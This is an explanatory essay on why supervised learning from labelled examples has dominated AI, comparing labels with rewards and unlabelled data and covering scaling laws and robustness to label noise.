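# Why learning from labelled examples has dominated AI, and what follows for systems that need labelled data

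## What supervised learning is, and the claim that it dominates

Supervised learning trains a computer system on examples labelled with their correct answers. It is a form of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that engineers write by hand. In the 2010s it was the usual way to build systems that transcribe speech, translate text or name the objects in a photograph. Those systems needed so many correct answers that the answers became scarce.

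LibriSpeech is a public collection of English recordings for training and comparing speech recognisers. The *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr* on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, shows one such example in full. The recording is stored as a long row of numbers, 16,000 for each second of sound, beginning −0.00048828, −0.00018311, −0.00137329. It is paired with the text "A MAN SAID TO THE UNIVERSE SIR I EXIST". The numbers are the input, and the text is the label, meaning the correct output for that input. A speech recogniser has to produce the text from the numbers.

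### How training works

LibriSpeech holds about 1,000 hours of people reading audiobooks aloud, cut into short recordings that are each paired with a transcript. The training set, from which a system learns, has 281,241 of these pairs. A separate test set of 5,559 pairs lets engineers check the finished system on recordings it was not trained on. They use a validation set of about the same size to choose between versions of the system during development.

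Most systems of this kind are neural networks, programs built from many layers of simple arithmetic units. A network's response to an input depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare to knobs in a review of the field for *Nature*. A typical system of that time might have hundreds of millions of them. Before training, the weights have no useful values and the output is nonsense. Engineers measure how bad the current weights are with a loss function, a formula that takes the system's output and the label and gives a larger number the further apart they are.

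Suppose a system has one weight, *w*, which it multiplies by its input, and the label for the input 2 is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2. A common loss function is half the square of the gap between output and label, so the loss is ½ × (2 − 6)² = 8. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* grows. Here it equals (output − label) × input, or (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that increasing *w* slightly would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small fraction of the gradient. With a fraction of 0.1, *w* rises from 1 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 2.88. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, which gives the correct output.

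Real training does this for all the weights at once. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output through the layers to find the gradient for every weight. In practice, as LeCun and colleagues describe, engineers average the gradient over a few examples, adjust the weights, and repeat with the next few until the average loss stops falling.

A low loss on the training set proves little by itself. A program that stored all 281,241 recordings with their transcripts would score perfectly on them but could not transcribe a new one. Engineers want generalisation, which is good performance on inputs outside the training set, and they measure it with the test set. For speech the usual score is the word error rate, which compares the system's transcript with the reference word by word. Generalisation is hard because similarity between raw inputs can be misleading. LeCun and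 colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may differ greatly in their pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, on similar backgrounds, may look almost identical.

### Learning from other signals

In unsupervised learning, the system receives inputs without the correct outputs. Clustering is the standard example. A program might sort recordings into groups of similar voices without labels identifying the speakers.

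Self-supervised learning also starts from raw data, but software automatically takes the targets from that data. For example, the software can hide the last word of "a man said to the universe" and use "universe" as the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning trains a system on a reward for what it did, without showing it the right answer. For example, a chess program that learns from wins and losses receives one result after forty moves, and that result does not identify the move that lost the game.

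### Ng's account of 2016

In November 2016, Andrew Ng was leading the AI team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, when he explained the field to business executives in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*. Ng (2016) wrote that almost all of AI's recent progress had come through one type of software, which takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. He called building this software supervised learning. The best A-to-B systems were deep neural networks, which he thought fell far short of the robots of science fiction.

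Ng called the need for data the "Achilles' heel" of the method, since a developer has to supply many examples of both A and B. A program that tags photographs containing people needs tens to hundreds of thousands of tagged pictures. A speech recogniser needs tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts, at least ten times what LibriSpeech contains. Ng concluded from this that data protects a business from its competitors more than software does.

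Ng's article rests on his experience, without a survey or count to support it. As the founding lead of the Google Brain team he had good grounds for a view, but he was describing the kind of product his own teams built. LeCun and colleagues, three of the researchers most closely associated with neural networks, had come to much the same judgement the year before, calling supervised learning the most common form of machine learning. Their review describes something closer to a test of the claim. Around 2006 researchers revived interest in deep networks by first training the layers without labels, which worked remarkably well when labelled examples were few. It later turned out that only small data sets needed this extra stage. So the dominance of supervised learning depended on a plentiful supply of labels. The review also mentions impressive results from reinforcement learning on video games,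 an exception that Ng's "almost" allows for.

LeCun and colleagues did not expect supervised learning's dominance to last. They predicted that unsupervised learning would become far more important in the longer term, reasoning that people and animals discover the structure of the world mostly by observing it. They counted training a layer to reconstruct its own input as unsupervised learning. Researchers would now call this self-supervised learning, and if it is included, the forecast has held up well.

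Ng also offered a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts. He added that such judgements are usually part of a longer business process, which somebody still has to work out.

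He gave no argument for the one-second limit, but one is easy to supply. A judgement that takes a second depends mostly on what is in front of the person, so a single input holds nearly everything needed to make it. Labels for such a task are also cheap, because one person can produce thousands in a day.

Ng's rule covers only short tasks, and as a limit on what AI can do, it has failed by a wide margin. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and then finds the task length at which a given AI system succeeds half the time. The language model GPT-2, released in 2019, reached two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, reached nearly two hours, according to emptysqua.re's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR published an update in November 2026,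 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks of about a working week, though they still fall short of people where the work calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. These are mainly software tasks, far from the snap judgements Ng had in mind, so the figures do not measure his rule directly, but they do show that the length of a task no longer marks the limit of what AI can do.

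### Where labels come from

The claim that supervised learning dominates means different things depending on who or what produces the labels.

Annotation is the deliberate labelling of data by people. Someone might look at a photograph and record whether it contains a person. Harder material requires skill, as when linguists mark the grammatical role of every word in a text. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) describes this skilled annotation as slow and expensive, and adds that even experts find it hard to agree.

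Other labels are by-products of things people do for their own reasons. The European Union translates its documents because its members need to read them, and every translation can serve as a label for the original. Broadcasters caption programmes for viewers. A website that shows an advertisement records whether the visitor clicked. LibriSpeech's labels are also by-products, since the readers were recording audiobooks and the reference transcripts come from the texts of the books. Halevy and two colleagues, all at Google, argued that the large stock of ready-made labelled examples explains why translation and speech recognition were the biggest successes of machine learning on language, even though both are much harder than sorting documents by subject. They were writing when translation programs consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, so their explanation does not depend on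 neural networks.

Finally, the data can supply its own targets. The nine words of the LibriSpeech transcript contain eight next-word examples, from "a" followed by "man" to the first eight words followed by "exist". For images, software adds a known amount of random noise and trains a network to predict the noise. Nobody has to annotate anything, so the datasets can be much larger. Halevy and colleagues compare the Brown Corpus, a million English words with hand-corrected grammatical tags, with a collection Google released in 2006. Google's collection held a trillion words of unfiltered web text, errors included, with counts of every sequence up to five words long. Anyone with those counts could estimate which word was likely to follow four others.

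Whether this last case still counts as supervised learning is partly a question of terminology, but the answer matters. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks it does count. In *The New Associationism* (2026), he argues that a label matters because it lets the training procedure score an output and correct it, whoever or whatever produced the label. On this view, language models and image generators are both trained by supervised learning. So, in part, are game-playing programs, which learn to predict how promising a position is, using their own later estimates as targets. Rothschild concedes that this definition risks covering everything, since almost any problem can be given some kind of score. He thinks the important finding is that so many problems have a version from which networks actually learn. He notes that some do not, since networks still fail to recover Newton's laws from observations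 of objects that obey them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the obvious opponent. Rothschild quotes him as saying, "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Rothschild agrees that animals receive no labelled training sets but replies that their brains may construct something similar by predicting what comes next and correcting the error. Even if Sutton is right about animals, that would not affect Ng's claim about software.

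Rothschild's broad definition is persuasive as an account of how networks learn, because the weights change by the same procedure wherever the label comes from. It is much less helpful for understanding scarcity. Annotators have to be paid, and translated documents exist only where somebody wanted a translation, but every written sentence supplies its next words as labels at no extra cost. Under the broad definition, supervised learning dominates AI more thoroughly than Ng claimed, but the shortage he warned of largely disappears, and the only remaining limit is the amount of text. If only annotation counts, his claim was too strong even in 2016, because much of translation and speech relied on pairs that were by-products of other work.

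Ng's examples, tagged photographs and transcribed audio, came from annotation and from such leftover pairs. The leading models of 2026 learn from a different mixture of data. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes a sequence common to all of them: self-supervised training on raw text, then supervised training on sample responses, then reinforcement learning from human preferences or from answers a program can verify. Developers rarely publish how much of each they use, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Most of the computing for its largest model went to predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) over 15.1 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning followed, with an automatic check scoring each attempt, and then supervised training on demonstrations, which used 330 billion tokens.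 Reinforcement learning's share of training has been growing across the industry. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, dates the era of scaling up next-word training to 2018–2023 and describes a massive shift towards rewards since then.

Ng claimed that learning from labelled pairs gives the best systems and that the pairs are hard to get. These claims fit together in 2016 because people had produced most of the labels, deliberately or in passing. It is unclear how far each claim still holds now that most training targets come from the text itself and a growing part of training uses rewards.

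## What a label tells a learning system that other signals do not

A label lets the training procedure correct every answer the system might have given, while a reward applies only to the answer it did give. Unlabelled data doesn't show whether any answer is right. The difference is easiest to calculate for classification, where the system picks one answer from a fixed list. Language models also do this when they predict the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

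### The correction from a label

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, *s*. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

*p*(i) = exp(*s*(i)) / Σ exp(*s*(j))

The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct answer, c:

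*L* = −log *p*(c)

The loss is zero when the system is certain of the right answer, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives *L* = −*s*(c) + log Σ exp(*s*(j)). The first term depends only on the correct answer's score and changes at a rate of −1. The second term changes with every score *s*(i), at a rate of exp(*s*(i)) / Σ exp(*s*(j)), which is *p*(i) again. So the gradient for each score is

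∂*L*/∂*s*(i) = *p*(i) − *y*(i)

where *y*(i) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. This is output minus label, the same quantity that moved the single weight *w* towards 3.

Suppose a system chooses among three classes and gives them scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum, 11.21, gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If the second class is right, the loss is about 1.42 and the gradient with respect to the scores is (0.66, −0.76, 0.10). Gradient descent can therefore use this one label to adjust all three scores in proportion to their errors, raising the second, lowering the first by nearly as much, and lowering the third slightly.

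### The correction from a reward

Now suppose the system isn't told the right class. It samples a guess from its probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models on rewards, adjust the scores to make the guess more likely, in proportion to the reward. A right guess therefore produces the same adjustment as a label, because the guess matches the label, while a wrong guess produces no adjustment.

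| Feedback | How often | Push on the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Label | always | −0.66, +0.76, −0.10 |
| Reward, right guess | 24% of the time | −0.66, +0.76, −0.10 |
| Reward, wrong guess | 76% of the time | 0, 0, 0 |
| Reward, on average | | −0.16, +0.18, −0.02 |

The expected policy gradient is therefore the supervised correction multiplied by the probability of guessing right, or *p*(c) × (*y* − *p*). An untrained model choosing among 50,000 words gives the right one a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so its average correction is about 50,000 times weaker than it would be with a label. It would usually make tens of thousands of guesses before learning anything. Engineers often subtract the average reward from each reward, so that a wrong guess pushes the system slightly away from that word. This makes training steadier but leaves the average correction unchanged, and each wrong guess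 still rules out only one of the 50,000 words.

Theorists call feedback "bandit" feedback when it tells a learner only whether its guess was correct. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) gives the example of a human rater judging a system's guess about an image. In *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, Daniely and Halbertal (2013) proved that with *k* possible labels, and some available rule that fits the data perfectly, such a learner can make at most about *k* times as many errors as one that sees the labels. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) showed that a factor of that size is unavoidable in the worst case. The factor may be smaller in real tasks, since a learner can often rule out most labels from what it already knows.

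The probability of guessing right varies from one example to the next, so a reward also changes how much the system learns from each example. If the signal were equally weak for every example, engineers could compensate by taking larger steps, and common training algorithms such as Adam rescale the steps automatically. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, compared several methods on tasks with one right answer and found that their average corrections all point in the same direction and differ only in weight. For an example that the system gets right a tenth of the time, cross-entropy has a weight of 1 and GRPO, a reward method used on language models, has a weight of 0.33. As the chance of a right guess approaches zero, GRPO's weight also approaches zero, while the weight for cross-entropy stays at 1.

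*Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) compares policy gradient and cross-entropy training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Because the labels were known, Osband could calculate the average policy gradient exactly, without the randomness of guessing. The network trained this way reached an expected accuracy of 4.2%, against 62% for the same network trained with cross-entropy, even though the policy gradient is designed to raise expected accuracy. Both runs used one learning rate, which may have suited cross-entropy better, so the size of the gap is less informative than its cause. The policy gradient gives more weight to photographs the network nearly gets right than to those it gets badly wrong. If the correct labels of two photographs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the policy gradient gives the first about nine times the weight of the second, while cross-entropy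 gives the second about ten times the weight of the first.

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes cross-entropy as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/*p* for the right word, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word, and 0 for all others. The reward is larger when the right word is less likely, which exactly offsets how rarely the model would choose it.

This is a problem when labels are wrong. Cross-entropy adjusts the system most where it gives the label a low probability, and a well-trained system gives most mistaken labels a low probability. Osband flipped some of the training labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training with cross-entropy led to fewer errors than training with the exact policy gradient when the labels were clean, but more once 20% of them were wrong.

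The multiplier also helps explain why developers train language models on text before they train them on rewards. If a model already answers a question correctly one time in four, its reward signal is only four times weaker than a label's, which is enough for reinforcement learning with automatic checkers to work.

### What the inputs leave open

Without labels or rewards, a system has only the inputs, and the same inputs are compatible with many different tasks. Ten photographs, for example, can be divided into two groups in 511 ways. A clustering program looks for divisions that put similar pictures together, but if the photographs show cats and dogs, some indoors and some outdoors, sorting by animal and sorting by setting may both do that. The pixels don't determine which grouping the user wants or, once the photographs are grouped correctly, which group to call "cat".

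A system can learn to label inputs without seeing any input paired with its label, but it needs a good deal of information about the labels themselves. *From Caesar Cipher to Unsupervised Learning* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2019) starts from a simple code that shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. A codebreaker who has never seen a decoded message can find the shift by comparing the letter frequencies in the code with those of ordinary English. Similarly, the paper's classifier adjusts its weights until its outputs occur as often, and follow each other in the same patterns, as real labels do. Unsupervised translation relies on a related method. The classifier can still fail if two labels are equally common and follow each other in symmetrical patterns, because the statistics then do not determine which group should get which name.

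Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They studied disentanglement, in which a network tries to discover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's size and brightness, and store each in its own variable. They showed that whenever two or more independent factors generate the data, those factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new factors that each depend on all the old ones but have exactly the same probability distribution.

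Suppose the size and brightness of objects in a set of images vary independently, each following a bell curve centred on 0 with the same spread. Let *A* be (size + brightness)/√2 and *B* be (size − brightness)/√2. Then *A* and *B* are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A world built from *A* and *B* could produce the same images, in the same proportions, as a world built from size and brightness. A program given only the images cannot distinguish these worlds, so any factors it learns will be mixtures of the true factors in at least one of them.

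More images would not help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a method as simple as copying the labels of the most similar training examples approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grows.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images have structure that a method with the right built-in assumptions could exploit. So Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random starting points for each setting. The method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. Some runs were good, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. When they used labels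 to choose settings and then retrained on the same data, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. When they applied those settings to a different data set and a different measure of success, the figure fell to 54.9%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

Disentanglement is a demanding goal, and a system may not need it. The same study found no evidence that better-separated factors reduced the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks. Other unsupervised methods still have the problem of selection, since somebody has to know the right answers to tell a good run from a bad one.

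### When unlabelled examples help

Developers often have a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Training on both is called semi-supervised learning. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, asked how far unlabelled examples could reduce the number of labels a learner needs. They studied the best case for unlabelled data, in which the learner knows exactly how the inputs are distributed.

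One of their tasks was to find a cut-off on a line, such as the blood-sugar level above which a doctor should diagnose a disease. They proved that for cut-offs and sets of intervals, when the inputs are spread smoothly, knowing exactly how the inputs are distributed reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. In the blood-sugar example, this is because the distribution of blood sugar in the population is the same wherever the correct cut-off lies, so studying it does not locate the cut-off.

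They conjectured that something similar holds for every kind of task, which goes well beyond what they proved, and other theorists have disagreed. *Unlabeled Data* (Singh et al., 2008) identified large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning significantly outperforms supervised learning, and *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* presents a further result in that direction. Much of the disagreement concerns what the learner may assume about the link between inputs and labels.

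The best boundary between two classes can run through a region crowded with examples, contrary to the popular assumption that it runs where examples are few. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the data looks ideal for the assumption. If one class follows a bell curve centred on 0 and the other an equally wide curve centred on 2, the best cut-off is 1, where the combined examples are most crowded. In another of their cases, with curves of different widths, cutting at the sparsest point gives an error of about 21%, against 17% for the best cut-off.

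*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) proposed a way to tell in advance when inputs alone will be informative, based on whether the input causes the output or the output causes the input. A gene's sequence influences how the cell splices (cuts and rejoins) the gene's message. The cell's machinery works the same way whatever the sequence, so collecting more sequences alone reveals nothing about how the cell splices them. In handwriting, the output causes the input, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The images carry traces of that process, such as clusters, so a large set of unlabelled digits helps.

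Some evidence suggests that unlabelled data helps when the output causes the input, but not when the input causes the output. Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed published experiments on 31 prediction tasks, which they sorted by their own judgement. In the seven where they judged that the output caused the input, unlabelled data reduced the error every time (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can give for seven tasks). In the nine where they judged that the input caused the output, there was no significant gain (p = 0.65). In a separate comparison of 26 classification data sets, only three were of this second kind. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results from language processing. In the statistical model of *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025), extra unlabelled examples of the cause don't help and may slow learning.

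Speech and image recognition mostly resemble handwriting recognition, because words produce sounds and objects produce pictures. If the hypothesis is right, unlabelled recordings and photographs should reduce the number of labels these systems need.

### The argument from quantity

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the 2015 review in *Nature*, has long argued that labels supply too little information to account for most learning. In his 2019 lecture slides, *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, he estimated how many bits of information each kind of training supplies, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. He put a reward at a few bits for some examples, a label at 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and self-supervised learning at millions. He compared them to a cake, with self-supervised learning as the sponge, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning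 as the cherry.

Choosing one of 1,000 image categories takes about 10 bits, while a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.6 million. Most of those 1.6 million bits record the exact shade of each pixel, including the grass behind a dog. Distinguishing a Samoyed from a wolf takes one bit, and a network could become very good at predicting grass without learning that distinction. The learner that Ben-David and colleagues imagined had unlimited information about the inputs and still needed nearly as many labels as a learner without it.

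LeCun's own slides support the distinction between how much information a target holds and how much of it bears on the task. He reported that filling in missing parts "works great" for text but only "so-so" for images, and that networks predicting video produced a blur, the average of many possible futures. Text did better even though a missing word carries much less information than missing video. A word picked from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, close to the bottom of the range he gave for labels. But a person chose each word for its meaning, so predicting it draws on the grammar and facts that users want a system to have.

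In slides from September 2025, LeCun (2025) still held that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data. This claim is too strong for image generation, since networks trained to predict noise now produce excellent pictures. His proposed remedy, learning abstract representations that support prediction, would discard irrelevant detail. His argument does establish that labels cannot teach a large network everything it needs to know about the world. Raw data can supply most of that knowledge, and labels can then indicate which part matters for a task.

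### Recasting problems so that answers can be scored

Much of the progress in AI may have come from finding ways to produce relevant targets, as Rothschild argues. In his view, the faster hardware, larger data sets and greater computing power that popular accounts credit would have achieved little if researchers had not first recast quite different problems so that a procedure could score each answer against a target. They did this for language by training networks to predict the next word, and for images by training them to predict the noise added to a picture. A network that can predict the noise can also remove it step by step to make a new picture.

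Chess required a more ingenious method, called temporal-difference learning, which uses a program's later estimates as targets for its earlier ones. Suppose the network rates one position at 0.5 and the position after the next move at 0.7. The later estimate serves as the target because it is closer to the end of the game, so the first rating moves up. Over many games, wins and losses come to affect the ratings of opening positions.

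Rothschild's caveat was that recasting counts only if networks learn from the result, and Kaddour's experiments show how much the form of the signal can affect that learning. In a toy problem, a small network had to reverse a string of ten symbols and received a reward only if the whole string was right. After training with GRPO, it got 50.4% of strings wrong. Kaddour's method kept the number of attempts and the kind of reward the same and changed only how training used the rewards. It converted the rewards for each group of attempts into a target set of probabilities, then trained the network towards that target with cross-entropy. The error fell to 7.4%.

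The historical thesis is harder to establish. The word counts that Google released in 2006 already supported next-word prediction, but with nothing like the abilities of today's language models. Those abilities also required larger networks, better designs and more computing power. Rothschild accepts that network design was essential. His thesis is most convincing as a claim that the recasting was necessary.

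Richard Sutton's objection is more fundamental than the remark Rothschild quotes. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that animals never receive examples of the right thing to do. They act and see what happens. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. He thinks language models lack something important because they learn what a person would say in a situation but have no goal of their own by which to judge whether saying it was right.

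As counterexamples, Patel noted that children go to school and that Arctic hunters learn to catch seals by copying their elders, because nobody could work out all the steps alone. Sutton called such learning a small addition to the trial and error and prediction that people share with other animals. Patel suggested that next-word prediction also consists of guessing, seeing what comes and adjusting. Sutton replied that the next word is an action for the model to copy and does not show how the world responds to what the model does.

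Part of this dispute is about the word "supervised", since Sutton accepts that animals learn by prediction, which Rothschild's broad definition counts as supervised learning. The substantive disagreement is about whether copying people is a good foundation. Patel argued that it lets a model get some answers right, which gives rewards something to reinforce. The policy-gradient formula is consistent with his argument, since under it a system that never guesses right receives no signal. He also pointed out that a model trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to discover the consequences of acting in the physical world. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said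 that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to methods that learn from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

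## How accuracy grows with the number of labelled examples

Labels had another advantage, which mattered most to the people paying for them. Engineers could predict how far the error would fall if they collected more. On many tasks the error of a supervised system follows a power law,

error = *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ

where *n* is the number of labelled examples, *a* depends on the task and the design of the system, and *b* sets how quickly the error falls as examples accumulate.

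Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log(*a*) − *b* × log(*n*), so the points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and *b* is the line's downward slope. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 20% of words wrong after training on 10,000 recordings and 10% wrong after 100,000. The base-10 logarithm of the error has fallen by about 0.3 and the logarithm of the number of recordings has risen by 1, so *b* is about 0.3.

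To halve the error, a developer has to multiply the number of examples by 2 to the power 1/*b*. That means 4 times as many when *b* is 0.5, about 10 times when it is 0.3, and about 1,000 times when it is 0.1.

The speech team can extend its line to forecast the error rate before paying for another label. A million recordings should bring the error down to about 5%, and ten million to about 2.5%. Nobody could make such a forecast for a plan to invent a better algorithm. The returns also shrink, since the first halving of the error took 90,000 extra recordings and the third would take nine million. A competitor with a tenth as many recordings would make only twice as many errors. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) is part of a body of research on making these forecasts from a small pilot set, often by fitting a power law.

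### Measuring the curve

The pattern is older than the success of deep networks. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) had to decide whether to improve a grammar checker by designing a better algorithm or by giving an existing one more data. Their task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". They hid the word and trained a program to recover it from the context, so any well-edited text supplied the labels and nobody had to annotate it. They gathered a billion words, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and trained four simple learning methods on increasingly large portions of it.

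All four methods were still improving at a billion words. In choosing between "then" and "than", the error fell from 3.8% with a million words to 1.2% with a billion, and for "among" and "between" it fell from 18.2% to 9.8%. If the error follows a power law, *b* is about 0.16 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second. Combining the votes of several methods, a standard way to gain accuracy, helped when data was scarce but made results slightly worse on the largest sets. Banko and Brill concluded that researchers should reconsider how they divided money between algorithms and data, but noted that very few tasks come with a billion free labels.

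Sixteen years later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured the curve for deep networks in four fields (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They trained networks on random portions of each training set, roughly doubling the size each time, and scored every system on the same validation set. For each portion they searched for the best network size, because a network of fixed size eventually stops improving as data is added. One speech recogniser with 1.7 million weights levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

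| Task | Measure of error | *b* | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph, five guesses allowed | wrong answers | 0.488 | about 4 times |
| The same, one guess | wrong answers | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | cross-entropy | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
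| Predicting the next word | cross-entropy | 0.066 | about 36,000 times |

The last column is calculated from the formula. Its figures for the two language tasks are only theoretical, because people's choice of words is never fully predictable and so cross-entropy cannot fall close to zero. Improvement at that rate is affordable only where labels are free, as they are here.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs moved the line down without making it steeper. Two speech recognisers with different structures had slopes of 0.299 and 0.296. A company could therefore expect the same proportional gain from more data whichever design it used, and could compare designs on small samples. This finding rests on a handful of network types, and the values of *b* are less settled than they appear in the table. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) cites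 later translation experiments in which *b* ranged from 0.35 to 0.48, depending on the languages. A developer has to measure *b* for each task and each definition of error.

Theory did not predict these slopes. Classical results give a *b* of 0.5 or 1 for simple problems. For example, *b* is 0.5 for estimating how often a coin lands heads, so four times as many tosses halve the typical error. Nobody had explained why error falls so much more slowly on real tasks.

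The straight line also holds only over a limited range. With fewer than about 25 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the networks did little better than guessing, so the first 25,000 labels barely improved accuracy. With enough data, the error levels off at a floor that more data cannot lower, either because the input doesn't determine the answer or because some labels are wrong. Hestness and colleagues did not reach that floor on any real task.

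Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google (2017) tested the curve for images at a much larger scale in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They used 300 million pictures that an algorithm had labelled from web pages, links and users' behaviour. About 20% of the labels were wrong. Some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses, for instance, were labelled "tortoise". The researchers trained a network on these pictures and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set for a particular purpose. Starting from the 300 million pictures instead of from scratch raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. On a test of finding objects in a scene, the score rose from 34.3 after initial training on ImageNet alone to 37.4 after initial training on both collections.

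These are modest gains for 250 times as many pictures. Sun and colleagues repeated the training on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures. Each roughly threefold increase added about the same number of points, which they called logarithmic growth. Under a power law, each increase would instead remove the same percentage of the remaining error. The two are hard to tell apart over a thirtyfold range, though logarithmic growth must eventually stop because no score can pass 100%. The larger network gained more, with a 152-layer network gaining 3 points on object detection and a 50-layer one 1.87. Training took two months on 50 processors, and Sun and colleagues thought that better settings would have shown a larger benefit.

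### Why imperfect labels still work

Whether a network can learn from 60 million or more wrong labels depends on how the errors are distributed.

If half the labels in a set of handwritten digits are replaced with digits drawn at random, an image of a 7 has a 55% chance of being labelled 7 and a 5% chance of being labelled as each other digit. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match these proportions, so a well-trained network gives 7 a probability of 0.55 and still answers 7. Over many examples, the wrong labels are spread evenly across the other digits and favour none of them.

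Suppose 60% of the photographs of white wolves are labelled "Samoyed", a breed of dog. The loss is lowest when the network gives "Samoyed" a probability of 0.6 for these photographs, so it learns to classify white wolves as dogs. Adding more photographs with the same share of wrong labels makes this mistake more consistent.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, when errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, some kinds of network approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, provided that the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. For ten digits the limit is 90%, the point at which the right label is no longer more common than each wrong one. The theorem concerns unlimited data, so it does not show how much a given amount of noise reduces accuracy on a finite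 dataset.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) measured how wrong labels affect accuracy. They kept every correctly labelled example and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network still classified 91% of MNIST's digits correctly, although only about 11 in 101 training labels were right, compared with about 10 if all the labels had been random. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

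The network needed more examples when more of the labels were random. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correctly labelled examples when there were ten randomly labelled ones for each (about 22,000 in total), and about 10,000 when there were fifty (about 510,000 in total). Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

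Rolnick and colleagues' design made label noise look less harmful than it is in practice, because the number of correct labels never fell. In practice a wrong label usually replaces a right one, and they found that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones. For the same number of examples, clean labels always did better.

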